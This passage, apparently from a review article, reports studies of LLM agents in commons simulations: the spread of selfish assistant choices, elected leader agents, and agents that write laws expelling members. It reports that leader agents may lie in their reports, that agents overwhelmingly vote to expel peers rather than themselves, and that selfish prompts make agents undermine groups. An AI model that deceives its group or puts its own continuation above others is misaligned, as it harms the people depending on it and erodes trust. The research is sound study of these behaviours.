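Even so, selfish strategies sometimes preserved the shared resource. In groups of four, Gemini's did well no matter how many members were selfish. In groups of 64, its collective strategies achieved only half of the possible benefit when everyone used them. Large groups were also harder for egoists in the lake example. But a small individual share shouldn't deter an agent with a collective instruction, so Gemini's collective strategies must have failed for some other reason, perhaps because they were too quick to stop cooperating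 when others did. In the public goods game, at least, they typically cooperated only if all the other players had cooperated in the previous round.

Willis and colleagues also simulated what might happen if people chose their assistants by results. Each of 512 simulated users picked a model and an instruction, compared results with another user, and tended to switch if the other user was doing better. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and for groups of 4 and 64.

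| Game | Users choosing collective, groups of 4 | Benefit achieved, groups of 4 | Users choosing collective, groups of 64 | Benefit achieved, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The benefit is measured on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total for the group) to 100 per cent (the best). Small groups probably do better because of chance in which agents are grouped together. If half the users choose the collective instruction, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents, who do very well and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective, and in a mixed group a selfish agent usually earns more than its collective neighbours.

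The simulation leaves out reputation, conversation and rules, which Ostrom found in most of the commons that lasted. It shows what happens without them when people copy whoever is earning most. In the groups of 64, even if every user had seen that everyone was worse off, any one of them would still have lost by switching back alone.

### Elected leaders

Some researchers have given the agents in GovSim ways to govern themselves. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) adds an election before each round of fishing. Four candidates write policies, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. The leader then sees everybody's true catch, writes a report on it and opens the discussion. The policy isn't binding, because agents still choose their catches privately. The leader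 can also lie in the report.

The candidates' prompts give them different attitudes. An altruistic candidate is told to maximise the group's reward even at its own expense, and a competitive one to do well while the others do badly. Prosocial and individualistic candidates fall between these two. Voters are not assigned an attitude. The agents most often elected candidates who were prompted to value the group's reward, and those leaders tended to appeal to norms and emotions. Self-interested candidates relied more on arguments that sounded logical.

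Across several high-performing models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders, and their total welfare was 55.4 per cent higher. The improvement may come partly from adding agents with better motives, rather than from the elections themselves. Groups without leaders consisted entirely of neutral voters, while every set of candidates included at least one agent prompted to care about the group.

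However, Faulkner and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of a space colony in which less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive. The team that ran the simulation suggested that selfish leaders put more pressure on others to contribute to the colony's upkeep.

### Agents that write their own laws

Leaders in that experiment could only persuade. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), a September preprint, let agents make rules that the simulation enforced, in a new version called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short uses its savings and starves if they run out. After fishing, agents talk and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each program on a copy of the lake and shows the voters what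 it would do. If a majority approves, the law applies automatically from then on. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, move savings around or expel a member.

Rehm used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Rehm ran each one five times in each condition, so every success rate below is out of 40 runs. A run succeeds if the group gets through all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Expelled members don't count as starving.

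| Lake | Most the group can take each round, in the end | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the tight lake, larger catches in the early rounds can just make up for the later shortage. On the fatal lake they can't.

Under abundance, the number of successful runs rose from 21 without laws to 30 with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none of its five runs without laws and four of five with them, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. If laws made no difference, an overall gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent. The improvement is plausible, since catch limits were the most common kind of law,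 but 40 runs are too few to be confident of it.

Laws made no significant difference on the other two lakes. When the fatal lake is full, it can feed exactly four agents, so one has to leave unless the group has savings. The agents often recognised this. Across all three lakes, 17 per cent of proposals would have expelled members the voters could identify, but only 1.6 per cent of those passed. Many of the 118 such proposals on the fatal lake were also badly drafted, and 91 would have expelled two or more members at once, often including the proposal's author.

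On the fatal lake, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, or from 1 run to 11. The difference is statistically significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.006), but Rehm does not report a corrected figure. Agents that reasoned longer proposed and passed more expulsions, and all 11 successful groups had expelled somebody. These agents seem to have expelled more members than necessary. In the 15 groups with extended reasoning that still had members in the last round, about two were left on average, though a full lake could feed four.

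Starting the group with a shared fund of 100 units raised the success rate by the same amount, and the group kept all five members in ten of those 11 successes. A full lake falls 7 units short of the group's needs each round, and the fund was large enough to cover that shortfall for the whole game if the agents voted to share it out. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

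Rehm notes that his result for reasoning conflicts with reports, including Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues', that stronger reasoning makes models cooperate less. Both results may be right. In the public goods game, a selfish agent that thinks harder finds that contributing costs it money, which can lead it to undermine the group. On the fatal lake, the same agent finds that it will starve unless something changes, which can lead it to save part of the group at the expense of whoever has to leave.

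### Voting to remove oneself or a peer

Rehm's agents were much more willing to expel others than themselves. They sometimes wrote a law in general terms, such as one removing whoever had the smallest catch, and then learned from the checker whom it would remove. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the proposal would remove a peer and 3 per cent of the time when it would remove the agent that wrote it. Seven of the eight models showed a gap in the same direction.

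To find out what influenced these votes, Rehm gave all eight models the same ballot, on a law removing one named agent, and collected 5,760 votes under varying circumstances. Without any added advice, agents accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when fish were abundant, 8 per cent when supplies were tight and 34 per cent when the shortage was fatal. Their votes evidently depended on whether leaving would help.

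When Rehm added one sentence reminding the agent of its duty to the community, acceptance of its own removal under fatal scarcity rose to 91 per cent. When he instead added a sentence telling it to act in its own interest, acceptance fell to 2.5 per cent. Across all levels of scarcity, the reminder raised agents' support for their own removal by 36 percentage points, but their support for removing a peer by only 6. The selfish instruction made agents 13 percentage points more willing to remove a peer.

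Other notes gave the agents information without telling them what to care about, and most had little effect. The agents responded more to procedural requirements than to the prospect of a peer's death. Support for removing a peer fell by 10 points with a note that the removed agent would not survive, and by 28 points with a note that removal required evidence, a documented violation and a prior warning.

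Agents also voted differently when they didn't know who would be removed. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and edited it so that it removed somebody either at once or in a later crisis. In 2,382 usable votes, the law got 8 per cent support when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. In two-thirds of the votes on the delayed version with a written summary, the agent's explanation mentioned the removal, so voters had not simply missed what the law would do. When the ballot named the future victim, support fell by 39 points if the victim was the voter and by about 5 if it was somebody else.

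On the 5,760 ballots about the single named agent, Rehm also asked whether the vote raised an ethical concern. The agents said yes on more than 90 per cent of ballots under every note, including the selfish one. They recognised a moral problem about equally often whether they went on to volunteer or to save themselves, so their votes changed because of something closer to motive than to moral perception. But the form asked about ethics directly, and a model may answer yes to any such question. A better test would measure how often the agents raised the concern without being asked.
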